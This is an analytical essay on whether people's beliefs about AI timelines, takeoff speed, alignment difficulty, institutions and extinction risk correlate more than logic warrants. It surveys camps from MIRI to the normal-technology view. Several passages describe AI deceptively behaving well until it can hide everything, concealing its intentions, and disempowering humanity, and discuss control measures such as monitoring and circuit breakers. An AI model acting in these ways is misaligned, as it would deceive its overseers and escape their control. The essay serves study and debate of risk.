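# Do beliefs about AI risk cluster more tightly than logic warrants?

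## What the camps disagree about and what clustering means

Researchers and forecasters disagree widely about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Such estimates depend on several separate questions, some about technology and some about politics, and the same people often take the worried side, or the unworried side, of all of them. Their answers may cluster because the questions are logically connected, or because of something besides evidence, such as temperament or the company people keep.

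### Four families of questions, and P(doom)

Most of the disagreement falls under four headings. "Timelines" are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or beats people at most work. The exact definition varies, and the dates vary with it. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk in February 2026, counted a system as AGI if it could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave that an even chance of happening by 2033. Others forecast narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can match the staff of an AI company sometime in 2027, according to wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

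"Takeoff" is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A person can expect AI to arrive late but take off suddenly, or to arrive early and take off gradually. "Alignment difficulty" is how hard it is to make an advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. The last family is about whether governments and companies will notice a danger and act in time. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger 2022) divides the four families into nine narrower questions. For instance, it separates how hard it is to design good rules for AI research from how hard it is to enforce them.

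P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the 1,321 who answered a question of this kind gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up. The median among the 59 safety leaders was 25%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. These numbers are less comparable than they look because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, people often leave out the time frame and mean different things by doom.

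P(doom) also differs from the other four answers because it is a conclusion based partly on them. We should expect people who think alignment is very hard to have a higher P(doom), but it is much less obvious why they should also think poorly of governments.

Ana and Ben are two invented people who disagree about AI risk. Ana expects AGI by 2030 and thinks AI will far exceed human ability within months of that. She thinks alignment is very hard and governments are too slow to help, and her P(doom) is 50%. Ben expects AGI no earlier than the 2070s, with gradual change even then. He thinks people can keep AI under control with ordinary engineering and that institutions will have plenty of time to adapt. His P(doom) is below 1%.

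Ana and Ben are loosely based on the AI Futures Project team, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The real groups are less neatly opposed than Ana and Ben. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that alignment is unsolved and that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about whether other means of control would still work on systems far more capable than people.

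A "crux" is a question whose answer would change a person's overall view of AI risk. A "package" is a set of answers to several cruxes that the same people tend to hold together, and a "camp" is the people who hold it. Showing that packages exist takes more people than Ana and Ben, and a way to measure how closely people's answers go together, because two people who differ on everything will always look perfectly sorted into camps.

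### What a correlation coefficient measures

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means people who give higher answers to one question tend to give higher answers to the other, and a negative value means they tend to give lower ones. Zero means there is no straight-line relation between the two. Here are five invented respondents.

| Respondent | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Chance that alignment proves very hard | Chance that governments act too late |
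|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| E | 90% | 50% | 20% |

To compare AGI with alignment, start from the averages, which are 50 and 30. Respondent A is 40 points below the first average and 10 below the second, and the product of −40 and −10 is 400. The same step gives 400 for B, zero for C and D, and 800 for E, so the products add up to 1,600. Two people on the same side of both averages push this total up, and a person who is high on one question and low on the other pulls it down. The last step is to divide by a number that reflects how spread out each column is, so that the result does not depend on the units:

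r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here *x* and *y* are a person's two answers, x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and Σ means "add up over all respondents". The denominator is √(4,000 × 1,000) = 2,000, so *r* is 0.8. The same calculation for AGI and governments gives exactly zero. Knowing when one of these five people expects AGI helps a good deal in guessing their view of alignment, but it doesn't improve a straight-line guess about their view of governments.

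Real correlations between opinions are rarely as high as 0.8. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi compares the correlation between height and weight among male college students, about 0.4, with data on 406 Americans, whose views on raising the minimum wage and on whether the police treat African Americans unfairly correlated at 0.44. Among the 59 safety leaders, the expected year of AGI and the probability of extinction or disempowerment correlated only weakly, at −0.25, with later dates going with somewhat lower risk. Squaring that correlation shows that a straight-line prediction from one answer would account for about 6% of the variation in the other.

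A correlation coefficient also depends on who is in the sample. If everyone surveyed gives nearly the same worried answers, there is little variation to correlate, and *r* may be close to zero even though they share a package of beliefs. The package shows up in the correlation only when the sample also includes people who don't hold it.

### Two kinds of correlation

The correlation discussed so far is between answers to different questions, across people. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this kind of connection "constraint" and defined it as how well one could predict a person's other opinions from one that is already known. Beliefs form a package when constraint across the cruxes is high.

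People's errors on a single question can also correlate. Suppose fifty forecasters all estimate the arrival of AGI from the same misleading chart. Their forecasts will all miss in the same direction, so together they will provide little more information than one forecast. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the "effective number of opinions".

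It is easy to slide from packages to shared errors, because both look like people agreeing too much. A simple model separates them. Put every answer on one scale, with higher meaning more worried, and suppose that

answer = truth + personal lean + shared error + private error

The personal lean is one person's tendency to answer every question too pessimistically or too optimistically. The shared error shifts everybody's answer to one question by the same amount. The private error is the remainder, which differs for each person and each question.

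Suppose 100 people each lean gloomy or cheerful on every question, typically by about 10 points and independently of one another. Their answers also contain private errors of the same size, but no shared error. Any two questions will then correlate at about 0.5, although the questions are unrelated. This is a strong package, yet the leans mostly cancel out, and the average of the 100 answers typically lands within a point or two of the truth. Now suppose that nobody leans either way, but everyone shares an error of 15 points on timelines. The correlation between questions falls to about zero, so there is no package, but the average timelines forecast is off by about 15 points however many people join in.

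Packages and shared errors therefore matter for different decisions. A package affects how far to trust each of a person's answers. If Ana's opinion of governments came along with her opinion of timelines, it is very weak evidence about governments. Shared errors matter when counting supporters, since they limit how much a long list of signatories adds. One cause can produce both. If Ana's friends all picked up their lean from one another, the leans no longer cancel out, and the camp has a package as well as a shared error.

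### The inference

Heninger came to the problem through a survey of climate experts. Those who expected the most severe damage, and had the least confidence in current efforts to prevent it, were also more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. He would have expected the opposite, since people with little hope in the usual remedies have more reason to consider unusual ones. He guessed that the experts answered the specific questions based on an overall sense of doom. He then wondered whether the same thing happens in AI safety, where he called the suspected cause a "general factor of doom". He acknowledged that he had no good evidence for it, only a "vague impression" that people's answers go together.

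Some questions about AI risk are linked logically or causally, and those links alone would make people's answers correlate to some degree, which we can call the "warranted correlation". If people's answers correlate more than that, and poor measurement cannot explain the gap, then something other than the evidence on each question is shaping the answers.

Many things besides logic could hold beliefs together. Converse thought that social forces bind political beliefs more than psychological ones do, and that psychological forces bind them much more than logical ones. He argued that a few people work out a system of ideas and everyone else learns which beliefs go together, often without learning why. His example of how arbitrary the result can be was the American temperance movement. By the 1960s it seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it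 had important alliances with the urban left, which people had justified equally well.

The inference applies to any camp, although the phrase "general factor of doom" refers only to the worried. If people who expect short timelines also tend to expect alignment to be hard, then people who expect long timelines tend to expect it to be easy, and the correlation is the same whether excess gloom or excess calm produced it. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, respondents who thought that people have overstated catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. The last two claims are separate, since a system with no goals could still be hard to switch off if a power grid depended on it.

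People may also share answers because they share a model of the world, and that model may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the parts of a worldview "form a tight bundle". In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they warn that anyone who mixes pieces of their view with pieces of *AI 2027* risks inconsistency. This is a fair defense against the charge of groupthink, but they accept that it also means that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about everything. However, they also say that, after a few common premises, their arguments about the economy and their arguments about safety are largely different, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. So if nearly everyone who accepts their economics also accepts their view of safety, something else must explain the link unless the common premises are strong enough to do so.

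Answers to unrelated questions can correlate simply because some people know more than others. Joshi imagines giving the public a hard physics quiz, in which the physicists cluster around the right answers and everyone else guesses. If half the people are physicists who get each question right 95% of the time, and the other half are right 50% of the time, then right answers to any two questions correlate at about 0.25. Joshi does not think political partisans can defend their clustering this way, because ignorance should scatter people's answers, whereas politics has a second cluster whose members consistently take the opposite side. AI risk seems to have a second cluster as well.

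Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, replies that clusters can be a sign of truth. If people think independently and have a 60% chance of being right on each of four unrelated yes-or-no questions, about 13% of them will get all four right, which makes the correct set of answers more common than any of the other fifteen. A second cluster can arise when people copy an opinion leader. Hedden's argument is a good reason not to treat a popular combination of views as suspect in itself, but it does less to explain a high correlation. His independent thinkers favor one combination, but each of them answers each question separately, so *r* among them is zero. For their answers to correlate, there would also have to be copying, differences in knowledge, or a real link between the questions.

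### The order of the assessment

An excess of correlation is therefore a reason to look further, and the steps depend on one another.

1. Describe the packages, worried and unworried, precisely enough to tell when someone has departed from one.
2. Work out the warranted correlation for each pair of questions. It is best to do this before seeing any data, since almost anyone can invent a link between two beliefs after learning that they go together.
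3. Measure the actual correlations in surveys.
4. Rule out errors of measurement. Vague questions, shifting definitions of AGI and samples drawn from a single community can all create a correlation or hide one.
5. Test the rival explanations for whatever excess remains. They include a shared disposition, communities that attract and reinforce the like-minded, and the pull of an employer or a discipline. People whose views cut across the packages are useful here, because they show which beliefs can come apart.
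6. Check each camp's past forecasts against what happened. A camp with a shared correct model should have done well.
7. Decide how much trust in each camp should change, including whether its agreement is a case of "suspicious convergence", meaning agreement too neat for evidence alone to have produced it.
8. Combine the opinions that remain, counting people who share their errors as fewer than their number.

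## Setting out the main packages of belief

Ana and Ben stand near two ends of the debate, but there are at least five packages of belief in public argument about AI. People who hold two of these packages fear a catastrophe. Those who hold a third expect slow change, those who hold a fourth expect fast change for the better, and those who hold a fifth care mostly about harm that AI is already doing.

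### Near-certain doom and substantial risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most pessimistic view. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI's *The Problem* covers all four families of questions. MIRI is fairly uncertain about timelines. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It is much more confident that such AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, because computers run faster than brains, developers can add hardware, and AI can help to improve its own design. MIRI argues that alignment is hard because developers "grow" AI through training without understanding what happens inside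 it, so training may change how an AI behaves without giving it the goals they intended. They would also have only one real try, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone before anyone corrected the mistake. MIRI thinks a solution could easily take several generations of researchers.

MIRI is also pessimistic about the people in charge. OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would succeed, because too few experts could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one. In a post on April 1, 2022, nominally a joke, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

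MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, but they think a strong enough response could prevent it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Cold War and the repair of the ozone layer as crises that people handled well. They also separate "hard calls", such as how events will unfold, from the "easy call" that building superhuman AI ends in disaster. Their argument depends little on when superhuman AI arrives, so someone could move the date to 2080 and keep nearly all of it.

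The policy that follows is a worldwide ban. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty from November 2025 says the treaty would start with the United States and China. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, although about 30 existing models had already used more than ten times that. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth roughly $500,000, would have to move them to monitored sites. As a last resort, members could attack facilities where someone was trying to build superintelligence.

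Much of the AI safety field treats catastrophe as a serious possibility but not a near certainty. The median P(doom) of 25% among the 59 safety leaders represents this package fairly well, though their answers ran from 5% to 95%. The AI Futures Project is the best-known group of forecasters with this view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that AI will take 2 to 10 years to enter a loop of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, but it thinks they can delay it long enough to prepare.

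How useful that time is depends on the speed of takeoff. A commenter on the version of *The Problem* posted to LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, complained that MIRI's conclusion relies on a very fast takeoff. The commenter argued that if researchers had three years with AI near human level before it became obviously superintelligent, it would be far more complicated to work out whether an AI takeover was likely. So two people can agree that alignment is unsolved and that AGI is near, but still put the risk at 90% and 25%.

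### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that better AI will quickly transform society. They compare AI to electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor split progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and firms, laws and habits change around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. American factories got little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Likewise, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect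 the largest economic effects to take decades, even if methods improve very fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument is largely separate. They describe how more capable AI could gain more power over the world, and how people could then lose control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable AI, so they hope to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AI from gaining that power, by limiting what each system can access and do. They borrow methods from cybersecurity and accident prevention, such as minimal permissions, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold. They think this is feasible because they don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. As tests of this view, they predict that AI will not clearly beat trained teams at forecasting political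 events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerously misaligned AI would ever get an important job. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a power grid. This reasoning is weakest against an AI that behaves well in small jobs because it is waiting for a bigger one. They accept that AI systems already deceive to some degree, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would hide its intentions successfully. The two sides therefore disagree about how capable AI will get as well as about alignment.

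Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They give no P(doom) because they think such numbers are too poorly supported to guide policy. Ben's estimate of "below 1%" therefore goes further than they would.

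"AI as Normal Technology" recommends "resilience", which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, through measures such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and wide access to AI for defenders. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, because that concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed to the same failures. MIRI's treaty would impose the kind of restriction the paper opposes, and MIRI thinks the openly released models the paper supports would help more people build something lethal.

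Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. A person can accept some of these without the others. A government might doubt the prediction, for instance, and still pay for early-warning systems. But the prediction depends on the prescription. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems themselves, so their forecast of gradual change assumes that people will keep those limits in place. If companies removed those limits and disaster followed, critics would say the prediction had failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody had taken their advice. This makes the package harder to test than a plain forecast.

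In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He was still making the case in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

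In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) argues that the normal-technology view underestimates the pace of change. Her evidence includes AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, a model that Anthropic withheld because the model found so many serious security flaws, and the spread of AI coding tools through the software industry. The mathematical results mostly show progress in capability, which Narayanan and Kapoor never said would be slow. The spread of coding tools challenges their view more directly because it shows rapid adoption, at least in one industry.

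### Acceleration and present harms

Accelerationists share the safety field's short timelines but expect AI to do mostly good. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called existing AI systems "smarter than people in many ways" and added that "the least‑likely part of the work is behind us", according to Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*. Morris groups him with the investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, who expect AI to bring abundance. Governments can hold a version of this package too. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

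Sinha's own complaint is that panic about rogue minds and promises of utopia both misdirect the public and hinder regulation of the systems that exist. This complaint is common among people who give priority to present harms, such as biased policing and hiring software, lost jobs and environmental damage. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con*, arguing that chatbots understand nothing and calling them "synthetic text-extruding machines".

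The claims that AI doesn't work and that it is spreading too fast can both be true, though Morris sees a conflict between them. An employer can replace good staff with a bad system, and the harm comes from the system being bad. Her evidence on distraction is more awkward for this camp. She cites Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that stories about extinction make people more afraid of extinction but do not seem to make them less worried about other harms from AI.

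| Question | Near-certain doom | Substantial but reducible risk | Normal technology | Acceleration | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Perhaps a year or two, probably under twenty | Often the early or mid-2030s | Decades for large effects; doubts that "AGI" is a clear idea | A few years | Very distant or never |
| Takeoff | Very fast | Fast once AI automates AI research | Gradual | Fast and welcome | None |
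| Alignment | Far beyond present methods | Unsolved, but time would help | Helpful, but other controls matter more | Gets little emphasis | Mistakes software for a mind |
| Institutions | Failing, though a ban could work | Need more time and information | Can adapt if they prepare | Will adopt AI quickly and spread the gains | Adopt flawed systems too readily |
| P(doom) | Above 90% without a strong response | Median near 25%, widely spread | Declines to give one | Small beside the benefits | A distraction |
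| Preferred policy | Worldwide ban | Slow down, disclose more, spread power | Resilience and wide access | Build and deploy fast | Regulate or refuse current uses |

Much of the detail about the acceleration and present-harms packages comes from Morris, who is a critic of both. People who hold those beliefs might well answer some of these questions differently.

### What the opposing authors both accept

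The views in *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* are closer than the table makes them look. In July 2025, one author from each side and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither, spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with eleven points of agreement, and Asterisk published it that November.

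Some of them depend on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the result would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their estimates in April.

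They expected AI to match experts on most existing tests within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They also did not expect AI to discover new science independently by early 2029. That joint forecast now looks wrong, because the mathematical results that Morris cites came before the middle of 2026, although people can argue about how independent the AI was.

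On policy, both sides want outside audits, whistleblower protections, and governments with enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. Both would keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, but they generally favor its spread through the economy. They also agree that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if a company made them in secret.

The remaining dispute is mostly about bottlenecks. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI does all the research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI needs long experience of the real world, which research inside a company cannot replace. A person's answer to this one question will affect their timelines, their view of takeoff, and how long they think institutions have to respond. Still, the signatories were willing to talk to each other, and no one from MIRI or the present-harms camp took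 part.

### Who draws the lines

People can describe their own package of beliefs, an analyst can devise a scheme and sort everyone into it, or a statistical method can group survey respondents who give similar answers.

People's descriptions of their own views are the best guide to why they think the parts belong together, but a weaker guide to where they stand. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject the label of AI skeptic and suggest that their view may already be the middle ground. Self-description also misses camps whose members would never use the name others give them, since hardly anyone claims to be in denial. Some people define themselves by what they reject. Watters (2026), a critic of AI, also rejects the "normal" label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

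Morris's VET framework is a good example of an analyst's scheme. She rates each narrative about AI on "valence", or how good or bad it makes AI look, on "effectiveness", or how well it says AI works, and on "trajectory", or how fast it expects technical progress, adoption and effects to be. This gives her four narratives:

- **Hype:** AI is good, powerful and advancing fast.
- **Doom:** AI is bad, powerful and advancing fast.
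- **Denial:** AI is bad, weak and advancing slowly.
- **Normalcy:** AI is neutral to good, moderately effective and advancing slowly.

The separate ratings in Morris's scheme are useful because they show that the normal-technology view is moderate about how well AI works but takes a strong position on speed. An earlier scheme by Gilardi and colleagues had categories for existential risk, acceleration, immediate risk and "balanced" risk. Morris points out that the normal-technology view would probably count as balanced there, a label that makes it sound like the correct answer.

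VET is less useful for measuring packages. It has no rating for alignment difficulty or for institutions, so it classes both MIRI and the AI Futures Project as Doom, although MIRI wants a ban and the AI Futures Project wants a delay. If each rating had only two values, there would be eight combinations, and Morris names four. At least one of the others has a serious defender. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, describes an existential risk that builds up gradually from many smaller harms. Someone who mainly feared that would think AI is powerful and dangerous without expecting anything sudden.

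The scheme also sorts statements, and the same person can make several kinds. Morris uses essays by Altman and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as examples of Hype. She also lists both men under Doom, as signatories of a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She cites Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book under Denial and their 2025 essay under Normalcy. This suits her aim of helping the public judge what they read. But measuring correlations between beliefs requires each person's answers to every question, which a collection of prominent essays can't supply.

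Surveys can also be used to group people by their beliefs, and Field's survey produced two viewpoints among AI experts. Groups found this way don't depend on anyone's labels, but they do depend on who answered and what the survey asked. Some grouping methods also produce distinct clusters even when opinions vary smoothly.

### Clusters within AI safety

Every typology is coarse somewhere, and the "substantial risk" column of the table is especially so. When the results from the 59 safety leaders appeared online, some readers objected that the organizers had invited people from one circle, centered on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. One commenter listed five other clusters of people who say they care about existential risk:

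- MIRI.
- Pause AI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful systems.
- Academic machine learning.
- "Multi-agent" and sociopolitical safety, which deals with how many AIs and institutions interact. The commenter belonged to this one and admitted that it was not yet well defined.
- Anthropic, which the commenter thought more favorable to racing than the circle at the summit, though without claiming that a coherent worldview lay behind this.

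These clusters differ in ways that P(doom) does not capture. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark believes that an AI able to build its own successor could exist within two years (*Import AI 458*, 2026). That is at least as soon as most people at MIRI would predict, yet Clark helps run a company that builds such systems, while MIRI wants to outlaw them.

Views within the group at the summit also differed. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more resources for preventing a small group of people from using AI to seize power, while on average the leaders leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Solving alignment would not stop people from seizing power this way and might help them, because an obedient AI would serve whoever controlled it. Two people at the summit could both have answered 25% while thinking of different catastrophes.

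## Working out which correlations are logically warranted

If Ana learned that AGI would not arrive until 2070, some of her other answers should change and others should not. How much each should change depends on the links between the questions. The warranted correlation depends on those links too, but also on how much people disagree about everything else, so a strong link can go with a weak correlation.

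The answers to each question run from unworried to worried, so a positive correlation means that worried answers tend to go together. The worried answers are early AGI, fast takeoff, hard alignment, incompetent institutions and high risk.

### Timelines and risk

If AGI arrives early, researchers have less time to work on alignment and governments have less time to pass laws, so people who expect it early should also give higher estimates of risk. Part of this link comes from how surveys word the question. They usually ask about a catastrophe before some date, often 2100, and AGI can't cause one before it exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 should give a fairly low figure for this century, however dangerous they think it will be.

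The best argument against a logical link between AI timelines and risk is that extra years only help if alignment is moderately difficult. If it is easy, developers will manage even in a hurry. If it needs several generations of researchers, as MIRI suspects, ten more years won't be enough. A person who is sure of either extreme can change their mind about when advanced AI will arrive without changing their estimate of the risk.

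The correlation between short timelines and high risk could even be negative. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that early arrival is safer because it makes a gradual takeoff more likely. With a later arrival, takeoff could be more abrupt because of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. A moratorium on large training runs, for example, would add to the overhang because chips would keep piling up. The essay also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and researchers would indeed have more to study once the dangerous systems were nearly there. But the overhang may already be large, since companies can still spend far more on computing than they do. And by the essay's own account, early arrival is safer only if the slower takeoff adds more safety than is lost by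 having fewer years to prepare. I would be surprised if it usually did, so a modest positive correlation seems right.

### Timelines and takeoff

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who did most to popularize the idea of a slow takeoff, defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so such a takeoff is slow only in relative terms. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that people mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner.

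Christiano argues that slow takeoff goes with short timelines. If takeoff is gradual, AI systems that fall well short of AGI are already very useful, so they attract investment and do some of the research themselves. AGI therefore arrives earlier than it would have if the weaker systems had been useless. If this argument is right, the two worried answers, fast takeoff and short timelines, should be negatively correlated.

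Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in writing how takeoff speed relates to timelines. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objected that the impact comes sooner only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that the two sides disagree about that date. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later, counting from today. Christiano, for example, expected both a smoother takeoff and longer timelines than many others in the debate.

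Christiano and Yudkowsky can both be right. Christiano holds the difficulty of building AGI fixed and considers how a smoother path would change when it arrives. Yudkowsky compares people who disagree about that difficulty, and a correlation across people is this second kind of comparison.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, weighed the two arguments in a comment on Heninger's essay. He accepted that slower takeoff speeds up research and so shortens timelines, but he thought a common cause, the amount of computing power needed to train AGI, outweighed this effect. If AGI takes relatively little, it will arrive soon and developers will quickly cross the gap between today's systems and AGI, whereas if it takes a great deal, AGI will arrive later and the crossing will be slower. He recalled Christiano saying something similar in conversation, that if AGI arrived by 2030, takeoff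 would probably be very fast.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates the effect of the common cause. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three, based on a median guess that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. With a median guess of 10³¹, those chances rose to 40% and 70%. One reason is that if AGI is very hard to build, the methods that automate a fifth of all tasks may be far from able to automate the rest, much as people automated most of the work of 1700 without coming close to AGI. Davidson called his probabilities far from robust. Progress has also been faster than he assumed, but that changes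 the dates more than the direction of the link.

Davidson's framework also includes Christiano's effect, because AGI arrives sooner if AI does some of the research leading up to it. But in Davidson's simulations, the same help shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who thinks AI will greatly speed up AI research therefore has a reason to expect both short timelines and a fast takeoff, the opposite of the correlation Christiano's argument suggests.

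A small model shows what the disagreement turns on. Put three things on scales with a standard deviation of 1: how easy AGI is to build, how early it arrives, and how fast takeoff is. (The standard deviation, or SD, is the typical distance from the average.) Let ease raise the speed of takeoff with strength *c* and bring AGI forward with strength *d*. Let a faster takeoff delay AGI with strength *k*, because weaker systems have helped less. Then

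r = c × d − k

With *c* at 0.6, *d* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.2, the correlation is 0.28. It would turn negative only if Christiano's effect were stronger than 0.48.

Nobody has measured these three strengths, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a rough idea of *k*. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its model's forecast for fully automated coding by about three to five years, in large part because its forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. This is a big change for anyone planning around 2027, but it is small next to the uncertainty about the date itself. One forecaster gave a range from 2027 to 2085, with a 20% chance that the date falls outside it. Kokotajlo's side of the argument looks stronger to me, although not all of that range comes from doubts about how hard AGI is to build.

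Someone could also reject both effects. Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump because a small improvement in design can apparently produce an enormous change in what a mind can do. Humans have nearly the same brains as chimpanzees, yet only humans build nuclear plants. If developers are going to stumble on such an improvement, the jump will be just as sudden in 2028 as in 2070, so you can't infer a person's view of takeoff from their timelines.

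The correlation between timelines and takeoff speed also depends on how people define AGI. The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she suspects many people who aren't worried about extinction combine very short timelines to AGI with a very slow takeoff. She adds that people with the shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to mean something milder by "AGI". A milder definition brings the date of AGI forward and lengthens the wait from AGI to superintelligence. This creates a negative correlation between the length of timelines and the length of takeoff among people who may expect exactly the same future. Cotra thinks that for a milestone everyone defines the same way, slower takeoff probably goes with longer timelines.

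### Takeoff and risk

Kokotajlo thinks timelines, takeoff speed and P(doom) should all correlate strongly, because short timelines leave less time to prepare and a fast takeoff leaves less time to react and correct mistakes. He was surprised that people's answers did not correlate more.

In a more concrete version, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, robots, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each year. If the answer is hundreds, a country with a six-month lead in AI might be centuries ahead in weapons, and a misaligned AI might have technology that nobody could defend against. If the answer is one or two, neither is likely. I find this the most convincing of the links, because the speed of takeoff affects both how much power an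 AI could gain and how long people have to respond.

The case against it is that people would waste the extra time. Yudkowsky's example is Covid, which developed fairly predictably while regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries stopped building vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. He also argues that gradual progress in ability can produce a sudden change in behavior, because an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well until it can hide everything. Davidson similarly argues that the impact of misaligned AGI could jump when AI systems realize they can disempower humanity.

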